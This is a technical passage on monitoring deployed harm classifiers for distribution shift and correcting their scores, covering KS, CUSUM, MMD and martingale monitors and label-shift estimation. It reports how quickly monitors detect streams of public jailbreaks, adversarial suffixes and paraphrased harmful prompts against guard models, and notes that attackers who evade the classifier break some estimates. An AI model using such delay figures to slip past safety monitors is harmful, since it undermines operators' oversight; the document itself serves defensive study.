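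## Detecting a shift and telling which kind it is

An audit sample measures a classifier's error rates for the period it covers. Reviewers can't label thousands of prompts every day, so between audits operators monitor what they can compute without labels, mainly the classifier's scores. A change in the scores is a good reason to label a new sample, but it doesn't show what has changed, because different shifts can move the scores in the same way.

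### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The simplest monitor starts from a batch of scores saved when an audit found the classifier working well. This reference stays frozen, since a reference that kept updating would absorb a slow drift. The operator also keeps a sliding window of the latest scores, say 100, and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic then measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

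D = max over *s* of |F_window(*s*) − F_reference(*s*)|

Here F(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 65% of the window's scores are, D is at least 0.25.

Two samples of 100 scores from identical traffic differ by more than about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so 0.19 is a reasonable alarm level for a single comparison. But the monitor makes a new comparison with every prompt, so eventually one will exceed 0.19 by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this problem on simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. When they ran a standard test with a 10% error rate once, the error rate stayed within 10%, but it quickly rose above 10% when they repeated the test as data came in.

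Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gets around this by setting the alarm level from null streams, which are simulated runs on ordinary prompts with no shift. Leong ran the monitor on 50 null streams, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those maxima. About 3% of such streams should then raise a false alarm. This rate holds only for streams of the simulated length, and only if live benign traffic resembles the null streams. The alarm level is also imprecise, because the 97th percentile of 50 numbers depends on the two largest.

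Rare harms are hard to detect this way. If a share ε of the prompts in the window comes from a new source, the true gap between the distributions cannot exceed ε. In one of Leong's tests, 30% of prompts came from a shifted set. With 100 reference scores, the alarm level was 0.292 and the monitor detected 4 of 10 shifts. With 500 reference scores, the alarm level fell to 0.187 and the monitor detected all 10.

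In the running example, a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 1.9% produces a gap of less than 0.01. Detecting a gap that small would require more than 40,000 scores each in the window and the reference. Counting flags works much better here. In 3,000 prompts, the classifier would flag about 54 before the change and 75 after it, and chance typically moves the count by about 7.

### A benchmark on safety classifiers

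Leong tested the KS monitor on four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models that Leong fine-tuned to classify harm, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are guard models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five shifted sets. Leong ran each classifier on each shifted set with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

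A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the shift began and a paired stream without a shift set off no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. With a window of 100, the alarm came 39.7 prompts after the shift on average. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the shift or on the paired stream.

The table gives the mean delay in prompts, pooled over both window sizes.

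| Shifted set | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Prompts rewritten in Singlish | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful passages in long benign text | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Public jailbreaks | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

Paraphrases took more than twice as long to detect with the guard models as with the small classifiers. Adversarial suffixes took longest with DeBERTa, the model they had been optimised against. An operator who replaces a classifier should therefore measure detection delays again.

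These delays are for a drastic change, in which the streams went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in one step, so after 40 prompts, 40% of a 100-score window came from the new mix. Nothing like that happens to a service where 1% of prompts are harmful. The benchmark measures how fast the monitor detects a constructed change in the scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy.

Some of the shifted sets were also flawed. Leong's software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only the benign wrapper in 200 of the 300 long texts. In a manual check, 14–20% of the paraphrases were refusals from the model asked to write them.

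Leong measured the false-alarm rates, between 2.0% and 9.5% depending on the classifier, on uniform benign prompts that overlapped with those used to set the alarm levels. Leong then tested DeBERTa on a mixture of 3,768 benign prompts that included general chat, code and creative writing. False alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and setting a new alarm level on the mixture brought them down to 2.6%. Leong had already removed prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so the problem may be worse in practice. As with the thresholds set on Dolly, the data used to set an alarm level have to resemble the service's own traffic.

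### Slow contamination and changes in the embeddings

A window of 100 prompts discards everything older, so a small but lasting change may never show up in it. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, instead adds up small excesses over time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is how far the latest score lies above the reference average, in standard deviations, and *k* is an allowance, which Leong set to 0.5. On normal traffic the total keeps falling back to zero. If contamination raises the average z to 0.6, the total grows by 0.1 per prompt and eventually crosses any alarm level. A second total can track falling scores.

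In Leong's simulation, the KS monitor detected at least 80% of shifts only once 20% of prompts came from the shifted set. CUSUM reached that detection rate at 4%, though it took about 930 prompts to raise the alarm. At 12% contamination, CUSUM detected every shift after an average of 88 prompts, while the KS monitor detected 55% of them after an average of 1,421.

The simulation made detection easier for both methods by drawing the shifted scores from a bell curve and starting each detector exactly when the contamination began. Even 4% is four times the total harm rate in the running example. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed benign traffic is also unclear. It rose to nearly 100% in one of Leong's runs and from 6.1% to 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the difference.

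Other monitors use embeddings, the vectors of internal activations from which a classifier computes its score. The usual kernel test computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity function that gives 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

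If the two samples come from the same distribution, this value is close to zero. To set the alarm level, Leong shuffled and split the reference embeddings 1,000 times and recorded how large the value became by chance. The test detected all 120 shifted streams at the first full window and raised false alarms on 0–10% of unshifted windows, depending on the classifier.

MMD can detect changes, including some attacks, that leave the scores unchanged. But it also responds to harmless changes in topic, language or formatting. It detected every shift equally fast, so its delay didn't indicate how serious a shift was. The shuffling controls false alarms only for a single test. To run continuously, CUSUM and MMD both need null streams, as the KS monitor does, and these control false alarms only for their own length.

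### Guarantees that last

A test martingale can limit false alarms over an unlimited run. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the traffic has changed. Each new score gets a conformal p-value, which is the share of scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that the p-values will not be spread evenly over that range.

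Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the gambler is betting on unusually high scores. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. On unchanged traffic these bets are fair, so the expected wealth stays at one dollar. A result called Ville's inequality then gives

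P(wealth ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*

An operator who raises the alarm at 100 dollars has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Twelve consecutive p-values of 0.02 would be enough to reach that threshold.

A lifetime guarantee can slow detection, because the gambler may lose most of the money during a long period without change. The alternative is to guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms, known as the average run length. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) obtains both kinds of guarantee by starting a new gambler at every prompt and adding up their wealth. If the starting stakes total at most one dollar, the lifetime guarantee holds, but gamblers who start late have very little to bet. If every gambler starts with one dollar and the alarm level is γ, the average run length is at least γ prompts.

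The average run length, which here is the average number of prompts between false alarms, has to suit the volume of traffic. Prinster and colleagues compared methods at an average run length of 20,000. On a service with 100,000 prompts a day, this would allow about five false alarms a day.

Both guarantees depend on exchangeability, which ordinary traffic violates. Users ask different questions at night than during office hours, and prompts from one conversation resemble each other. An alarm may therefore be statistically correct but of no interest. Leong recommends sampling from independent sessions and treating alarms as a reason to investigate.

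Leong's own martingale monitor raised false alarms on at most 1% of streams without a shift for each of the four classifiers, but it was often less sensitive than the KS monitor. In a simulation where contamination of Llama Guard's traffic rose gradually to 20%, the martingale monitor detected 13% of shifts, compared with 97% for the KS monitor. The martingale monitor's theoretical guarantee covers only 50 prompts, so its low false-alarm rate is an empirical result.

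### Why an alarm does not name the shift

As the first section showed, a rise in the flagged share can come from more harm or from more false alarms. If the share in the running example rises from 1.79% to 2.5% and triggers a monitor, at least three explanations fit. The figures are per 100,000 prompts, of which the classifier now flags 2,500.

| What happened | Harm rate | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
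|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts of the same kinds (label shift) | 1.9% | 1% | 1,519 | 380 |
| More prompts like those already flagged, harmful and benign alike (covariate shift) | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1,117 | 199 |
| More benign prompts that look harmful (covariate shift) | 1% | 1.7% | 800 | 200 |

The first and last rows call for opposite actions. If the harm rate has risen, the operator may want to lower the threshold. If the false-positive rate has risen, perhaps because a chemistry department has joined the service, the operator should raise it, at least for those users. An operator who guesses wrong will either flag even more innocent chemists or miss a larger share of a growing number of harmful prompts.

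More unlabelled traffic would not settle which kind of shift has occurred. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an operator who has perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs. They prove that this operator still cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy without assumptions strong enough to determine p(*y*|*x*), the chance that each input is harmful. In their example, the inputs in each class follow a bell curve, and the new data mix the two curves in different proportions. The same inputs then imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift, so no method can be right in both cases.

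Methods for estimating accuracy without labels can still work on many shifts. Garg and colleagues' method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of old items scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate on those items. It then uses the share of new items scoring below that threshold as its estimate of the new error rate. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also prove that the method fails on some shifts, and nobody can tell from unlabelled data whether the current shift is one of them.

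A steady flagged share doesn't rule out a shift either. Suppose the harm rate doubles to 2% while a new way of disguising requests halves the detection rate to 40%. The flagged share is then 1.78%, almost unchanged, but the classifier misses 1,200 harmful prompts instead of 200.

### Monitoring with a stream of labels

If some labels keep arriving, the operator can monitor the error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the calibration data and a lower bound on the error rate in live traffic, updated as labels arrive. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The live bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every label and still cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The method allows any kind of shift and works with delayed labels.

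It also ignores shifts that do no damage. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits, moving the digits sideways looked like the mildest change to a person, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the classifier's performance. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is longer when the increase in error is smaller.

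The operator of a harm classifier needs one monitor for false positives among benign prompts and another for misses among harmful ones. The overall error rate is the wrong thing to track because a classifier that flagged nothing would make only 1,000 errors per 100,000 prompts, while the one in the running example makes 1,190. The monitor for misses will be slow to detect a shift because few of the labelled prompts are harmful.

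The version of the method that allows for gradual drift tracks the average error since monitoring began, which dilutes recent changes. Nine months with a 1% false-positive rate followed by one month at 1.7% average out to 1.07%. Restarting the monitor fixes this, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) add model-made labels, using the prediction-powered correction from the previous section. They monitored a language model answering exam-style questions, with one true label and fifteen model-made labels per step. After they introduced harder questions, the average error passed the tolerance at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 using true labels alone. With a stronger labelling model, it came at about step 450.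 The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the model-made labels are. However, most of these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

WATCH uses labels to help find the cause of an alarm. It runs one martingale on the inputs alone and another on how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. Once the input martingale detects a change, the label martingale reweights the old data to account for the new mix of inputs. If only the input martingale has risen, the shift is harmless or the reweighting has corrected for it. If only the label martingale rises, Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept shift, and if both rise, a covariate shift too severe to correct.

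On three tabular datasets, their label martingale detected concept shifts after 116 to 190 items on average, compared with 537 to 803 for the lifetime version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Every label was available immediately, which no chatbot operator can expect. The diagnosis also has no separate category for label shift. A change in the harm rate usually changes both the mix of inputs and the chance that an ambiguous input is harmful, so it could raise both martingales and look like a severe covariate shift.

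Monitors for particular harms can detect changes that a global monitor averages away. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared news-site comments from 2017 with earlier ones. Its measure of overall change in the text was 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30, and the share of comments predicted to be toxic fell by 0.1 percentage points. But the share that attacked someone's identity rose by 3.3 points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 points. The monitors for these two harms raised alarms.

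Both of those monitors used labels. Because of how Xin and colleagues sampled the 2017 test comments, about half were toxic, which may help explain why the predicted share barely moved. They also chose the seven alarm levels by hand and acted whenever any one of them was exceeded, so the system has no known false-alarm rate. An operator who copies the design should set all the levels together on null streams.

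### Working out which shift it is

After an alarm, the operator first rescores a fixed set of old prompts with the live system, which requires no labels. If the scores have moved, the classifier or the software around it has changed, as happened in Shire and Kim's model updates. The operator can fix that before looking for a shift in the traffic.

Next, reviewers relabel about 200 old prompts under the current policy, without seeing the old labels. Most of the prompts should come from near the threshold. If reviewers normally disagree on 5% of such prompts, about 10 labels will change even without concept shift, so 25 changes would be strong evidence of it. The reviewers also need to know the setting in which the prompts now appear, such as a novel-writing app, or they will only catch changes in the policy.

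If the old labels are still correct, reviewers label 200 randomly chosen flagged prompts from live traffic. About 122, 89 or 64 of them would be harmful under the three explanations in the table above, and chance would typically shift each count by about 7. This check takes little labeling and can distinguish the three explanations, but it gives no information about harmful prompts the classifier doesn't flag.

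Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class, harmful or benign, should also stay the same. The operator can test this on a random sample of live prompts by comparing each class's scores with those of the same class in the calibration data. The test works well for benign prompts, since a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.7% would increase the flags among 3,000 of them from about 30 to about 51. It is weak for harmful prompts because a random sample of 3,000 prompts contains only about 30 harmful ones.

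Under covariate shift, by contrast, prompts of the same kind are harmful as often as before. To test for this, the operator compares the harm rates of old and new prompts that match in topic, language and score. Matching on score alone is not enough, because different kinds of prompt can get the same score.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, turn these comparisons into formal tests. They measure each change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and split the total in two ways:

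total change = change in p(*x*) + change in p(*y*|*x*) = change in p(*y*) + change in p(*x*|*y*)

To estimate these terms, they train a model to tell old items from new ones. For most of the tests, they then shuffle the "old" and "new" tags to see how large a value chance would produce. For p(*x*|*y*), the term relevant to label shift, they shuffle within each class. The test for p(*y*|*x*) needs an estimate of how likely each input is to be harmful, and its false-alarm rate can rise if that estimate is poor. The tests also assume random samples, so an audit sample stratified by score needs adjustment before it can be used.

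Some new prompts will have no counterpart among the old ones. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined in that case. The operator should set these prompts aside and label them separately.

Each result licenses a different correction:

| What the labels show | Kind of shift | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
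| Old prompts now get different labels | Concept shift | Relabel the affected prompts and recalibrate |
| Old labels stand, each class scores as before, and the harm rate has changed | Label shift | Correct the scores for the new harm rate |
| Old labels stand, matched prompts are harmful as often as before, and the mix has changed | Covariate shift | Reweight the old labels |
| Neither pattern fits | Mixed shift | Calibrate on newly labelled live traffic |
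| New prompts have no old counterpart | Outside the calibration data | Label the new prompts |

The operator should make these comparisons separately for each major type of harm that has enough labels, because pooling the types can make a change in their proportions look like a mixed shift. A test may also find no difference because it included too few harmful prompts. When the evidence is that limited, recalibrating on new labels is safer than using a correction that depends on identifying the type of shift correctly.

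## Correcting scores when the harm rate changes

Label shift, in which only the harm rate changes, is the easiest shift to correct. The classifier's error rates on harmful and harmless prompts each stay the same, so a short formula can correct its scores. But the formula requires the new harm rate, and estimates of that rate from unlabelled traffic are unreliable when only about 1% of prompts are harmful.

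### The correction

The formula works with odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a prompt is harmful = harm odds × p(*x*|harmful) / p(*x*|benign)

where the harm odds are the harm rate written as odds. Label shift leaves the ratio at the end unchanged, so

new odds = old odds × (new harm odds / old harm odds)

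Suppose a developer calibrated the classifier on data in which half the prompts are harmful, so the old harm odds are 1. In traffic with a 1% harm rate, the harm odds are 1/99. A score of 0.9, which is odds of 9, then becomes odds of 9/99, or a probability of 8.3%.

The formula works only if the old scores are calibrated. If only 60% of the prompts that scored 0.9 in the old data were harmful, the correct probability is 1.5%, and the formula gives more than five times that.

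The correction preserves the order of the scores, so it matters only to operators who read a score as a probability. For example, an operator who wants to flag every prompt that is more likely harmful than benign would have to flag only uncorrected scores above 0.99 in this traffic. An operator who sets the threshold to meet a limit on false positives can apply the same correction to the threshold and flag exactly the same prompts as before.

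Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker tried the correction on three medical datasets in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). They trained small neural networks on balanced data and tested them on data in which one class made up 20%. Correcting with the true rate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer.

Correcting a classifier's scores can raise its accuracy but make it miss more cases. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, corrected an image classifier's scores under severe shift and found that accuracy rose slightly but the average detection rate across classes fell significantly. The corrected classifier assigned fewer images to the rare classes, which removed both false and true positives. Similarly, an operator who corrects harm scores downwards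 and leaves the threshold at 0.5 would get fewer false alarms but miss more harmful prompts. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the operator should set the threshold below 0.5, based on how much worse it is.

### Estimating the harm rate from the flagged share

Label shift keeps the detection rate *r* and the false-positive rate *f* at their calibration values, which leaves one unknown in the identity from the first section:

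harm rate = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the running example, this gives (0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 1.0%. Pinterest uses the same formula to correct for its labelling model's mistakes.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the method to any number of classes and call it black box shift estimation, or BBSE. It starts from the confusion matrix *C*, which records how often each verdict and each true class occur together in the calibration data. The unknowns are the importance weights *w*, the ratio of each class's new share to its old one:

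live share of each verdict = *C* *w*, so *w* = *C*⁻¹ × live share of each verdict

In the running example, where half the calibration data is harmful, solving for the weights gives 0.02 for harmful prompts and 1.98 for benign ones, which again means a harm rate of 1%. BBSE works even if the scores are uncalibrated or inaccurate. It assumes label shift, and it requires that every class in the new traffic also appears in the old data and that *C* has an inverse, which with two classes is true whenever the detection rate differs from the false-positive rate.

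Using more than two classes helps when the mix of harms changes. In the example from the first section, the classifier catches 90% of fraud and 50% of self-harm, and the two swap proportions while the harm rate stays at 1%. The flagged share falls to 1.59%, so the two-class formula underestimates the harm rate at 0.75%. If the classifier also reports which harm it found, the operator can treat fraud, self-harm and benign as three classes, and BBSE can recover all three shares.

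Lipton and colleagues also bound the estimation error. Their bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of *C*, which for a perfect classifier equals the share of the rarest class, so it is more useful when the calibration data contain plenty of harmful prompts. The bound applies from about 2,500 labelled items if half of them are harmful, but only from about 13 million if 1% are. BBSE can work with far fewer than 13 million, but without this guarantee.

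With little data, the estimated *C* can be close to having no inverse, and small errors in it then produce wild weights. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, propose a regularised version, RLLS, that penalises weights far from 1. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark on which label shift holds only loosely, uses RLLS by default and writes it as

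minimise ‖*C* *w* − live share of each verdict‖ + λ ‖*w* − 1‖

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues then shrink the weights further towards 1 when they have few live items. In a test on handwritten digits, ignoring the weights worked best with very few live items, partial weights with 10 to 500, and full weights with more than 1,000. Their error bound also has a term for departures from label shift, and this term is twice as large with full weights as with none.

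For harm classifiers, weights of 1, which mean no shift, can be a poor target to shrink towards. If half the calibration data is harmful, shrinking the weights halfway to 1 turns an estimated harm rate of 1% into 25.5%. It makes more sense to shrink towards the harm rate from the last audit.

### Estimating the harm rate from all the scores

BBSE uses only the verdicts, so a prompt just above the threshold counts as much as one that scores 0.99. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the scores themselves. It is a case of expectation-maximisation, or EM, a general procedure for estimating quantities that depend on unseen labels:

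1. Start with the old harm rate as a guess.
2. Correct every live score for the guessed rate, using the odds formula.
3. Average the corrected scores, and use this average as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the running classifier gives only two scores, both calibrated at a 1% harm rate: 0.447 for flagged prompts and 0.00204 for the rest. The harm rate then doubles, and the classifier flags 2,580 of 100,000 prompts. The first round uses the old rate, so the scores don't change, and their average is

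(2,580 × 0.447 + 97,420 × 0.00204) / 100,000 = 1.35%

| Round | Guess | Flagged prompts' score | Other prompts' score | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.447 | 0.0020 | 1.35% |
| 2 | 1.35% | 0.523 | 0.0028 | 1.62% |
| 3 | 1.62% | 0.568 | 0.0033 | 1.79% |

After eight rounds the guess is 1.99%, and it settles at 2%. BBSE gives the same answer when there are only two scores. EM has an advantage when scores vary more, because high scores carry more information about the harm rate than borderline ones. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. This resolves the concern raised by Saerens and colleagues that EM might get stuck at a wrong answer.

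Because EM averages scores as if they were probabilities, miscalibration can look like a shift in the harm rate. Suppose flagged prompts score 0.9 when only 44.7% of them are harmful. Even if the traffic has not changed, EM will converge to a harm rate of 2.1% instead of the true 1%.

Alexandari and colleagues fix this in two ways. They set the old harm rate in the formula to the average score on the calibration data, which is 1.8% here, rather than the labelled rate of 1%. On unchanged traffic, EM's estimate then stays at 1.8%, the ratio of new to old is 1, and so the scores don't change. They also add a bias term for each class to temperature scaling, because temperature scaling alone can't correct a classifier that scores everything too high. With two classes, the combination amounts to Platt scaling, which divides the logit by a constant and adds another.

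### How the methods compare

In Alexandari and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, whether EM or RLLS did better depended on calibration. Under severe shift with 8,000 labelled images and no calibration, the squared error of EM's weights was about nine times that of RLLS's. The ratio was nearly eight with temperature scaling and about a quarter with the bias terms. RLLS did slightly better in some tests with 100 classes and mild shift. On retinal photographs, where the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%, correcting the scores with EM raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points with the bias terms and 1.4 without calibration.

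Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* why EM outperforms the other methods. They prove that with calibrated scores, EM converges to the true weights under the same invertibility condition as BBSE. In their experiments, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the other methods. The advantage disappeared when they gave EM only the classifier's verdicts, so it must come from the finer detail in the scores. They also split EM's error into a part that shrinks with more live data and a part that depends on miscalibration and that more data does not reduce.

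Zhang and colleagues' method, LEIP, first counts the predicted classes of the prompts or images the classifier is most confident about. It then works through the rest from most to least confident, correcting each one's score for the class shares counted so far and adding its predicted class to the count. The table shows the error, in thousandths, of the estimated weights on CIFAR-10 under severe shift with 2,500 labelled images.

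| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Temperature scaling with bias terms | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

LEIP looks poorly suited to rare harms. It counts each prompt only toward its more likely class, and a flagged prompt in the running example has a 44.7% chance of being harmful. If every flagged prompt had that score, LEIP would count no harmful prompts.

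None of these tests used a harm classifier. In all of them, the researchers created the shift by resampling the classes, which guaranteed label shift. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, note that the same is true of most research on estimating class shares, and that covariate and concept shift have received much less attention.

Even under these favourable conditions, the estimates were worst for the rarest classes. In an artificial problem from Saerens and colleagues, the average estimate for a class that made up 10% of the data was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. They had measured the confusion matrix on the classifier's own training data, where the classifier probably made fewer errors than it would on new data. If the measured false-positive rate is too low, the estimated share is too high.

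BBSE and RLLS can estimate the harm rate from uncalibrated scores, but the odds formula needs calibrated ones. Alexandari and colleagues found that correcting uncalibrated scores sometimes lowered accuracy, regardless of which method estimated the weights. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier on weighted data, but this has worked less well than expected with deep neural networks.

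### Why low harm rates are hard to estimate

In the running example, more than half of the flagged prompts are false alarms, so the estimated harm rate is a small difference between two similar numbers. With 1.79% flagged, the estimate is 1.0%. If the traffic comes from a specialised domain where the false-positive rate is 1.5%, the same flagged share implies

(0.0179 − 0.015) / (0.80 − 0.015) = 0.37%

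An error of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate has therefore made the estimate nearly three times too high. If the true harm rate were 0.04%, as Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, a false-positive rate of 0.97% instead of the assumed 1% would lower the estimate to 0.002%.

If the classifier flags only 0.9% of prompts, less than the assumed false-positive rate, the estimated harm rate is −0.13%. The usual remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero, but that turns every corrected score into zero, so the classifier would stop flagging prompts. EM can't produce a negative estimate, but it can also end at zero. An operator should set a floor for the estimated harm rate, such as the lower end of the last audit's interval.

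The formula can also overestimate the harm rate. If a chemistry department joins and its traffic has a 5% false-positive rate, the classifier flags 5.75% of its prompts. The formula counts the extra flags as harm and gives an estimated harm rate of 6.0%. A chemist's harmless question that scored 0.3 would then be corrected to 0.73, so a correction caused by false alarms would produce more of them.

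Even when the assumption holds, the estimate is noisy. Its variance is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*m* + (1 − π)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + π² *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁] / (*r* − *f*)²

where π is the harm rate, *q* is the flagged share of *m* live prompts, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of benign and harmful prompts in the calibration data. With 100,000 live prompts, 3,000 benign ones and 500 harmful ones, the 95% interval around 1.0% is ±0.46 percentage points. Unlimited live traffic would narrow it only to ±0.45, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate.

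Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 points takes about 23,300 benign prompts, which a random sample of about 23,500 old prompts would supply. Reviewers can label just the 420 or so that the classifier flags, since nearly all of the others are benign and the few harmful ones barely change the denominator. Labelling about 9,900 random live prompts would give the same precision without assuming label shift.

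A better option is to label flagged prompts from the live traffic itself:

harm rate = flagged share × precision / detection rate

If 89 of 200 flagged prompts are harmful, this gives 0.0179 × 0.445 / 0.80 = 1.0%, with an interval of about ±0.16 points. In the specialised domain, about 33 of the 200 would be harmful, and the estimate would correctly drop to 0.37%. This method requires no assumptions about benign prompts, but it works only if the detection rate has not changed, so it fails when attackers learn to evade the classifier.

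### Updating the estimate continuously

Harm rates can change by the hour, and an operator may want the correction to keep up, but estimates from small batches are noisy. The running classifier flags an average of 18 prompts in a batch of 1,000, and a batch with only nine flags gives a negative estimate of the harm rate. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but delays the response to a real change.

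Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study this trade-off in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*. Their algorithm applies BBSE to each new unlabelled batch, uses the estimated class shares to reweight the losses on the original labelled data, and updates the model by a small step. They keep negative share estimates because these offset overestimates in other batches, and replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards. The right step size depends on how fast the class shares are changing, which nobody knows in advance, so they run several learners with different step sizes and combine them.

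The benchmark is an ideal learner that uses the best model for every batch. Over *T* batches, the total extra loss relative to this learner grows at most in proportion to *V*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3), where *V* is the sum of all changes in the class shares. The bound on the average extra loss per batch is therefore proportional to (*V*/*T*)^(1/3), so it halves if the class shares change one-eighth as much per batch. A second version of the method does better when the shares follow a pattern, such as a daily cycle.

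Averaging over batches removes only random noise. If the false-positive rate in the new traffic is 1.5% and the algorithm assumes 1%, every batch's estimate will be biased in the same direction. The guarantee also holds only if no new classes appear, so it doesn't cover new kinds of harm.

### Choosing what to hold stable

Estimating the harm rate without new labels requires reusing something from the old data. BBSE and EM reuse the distribution of scores within each class. The alternative is to reuse the calibration curve, which gives the share of harmful prompts at each score. The estimated harm rate is then the average calibrated score in the new traffic.

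EM's first round also produces this average. When the flagged share in the running example rises from 1.79% to 2.58%, the estimated harm rate is 1.35% if the calibration curve is stable and 2% if the score distributions are stable. The first assumption dampens changes and keeps the estimate within the range of the calibrated scores, here 0.2% to 44.7%, while the second amplifies changes and can push the estimate to 0% or 100%.

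Wu and Resnick measured the cost of a wrong choice with simulated data in which they knew which of the two was stable.

| What was stable | Classifier | True rate | Estimate from stable score distributions | Estimate from a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
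| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The estimates were good under the right assumption, even with a weak classifier. Under the wrong assumption, they were tolerable with a strong classifier but badly wrong with a weak one. These harm rates are far higher than those in chatbot traffic, where even a good classifier leaves much more doubt about which flagged prompts are harmful.

The choice of assumption also changed the conclusions in Wu and Resnick's study of news comments. In late 2022, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit when they assumed stable score distributions, but more toxic when they assumed a stable calibration curve. An update to Perspective API in May 2022 helped them test the assumptions, since toxicity on the platforms is unlikely to have changed at the same moment. After recalibration for the new version, the estimates based on a stable calibration curve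 barely changed, while those based on stable score distributions fell sharply. Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to prefer the stable calibration curve assumption for toxicity. They suggest repeating the comparison with any two independent classifiers and trusting the assumption under which the two agree.

### Testing the assumption

Before collecting labels, an operator can look for signs that the label shift assumption has failed by estimating the harm rate at several thresholds. If the assumption holds, the estimates should be about the same. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 60% of harmful prompts and flags 0.1% of benign ones. If the usual threshold now flags 2.5% of prompts and the stricter one flags 0.75%, the estimated harm rates are 1.9% and 1.1%. With 100,000 prompts and well-measured error rates, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance, and an increase in borderline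 benign prompts is a more likely cause. Even if the estimates agreed, the operator would still need labels to confirm label shift.

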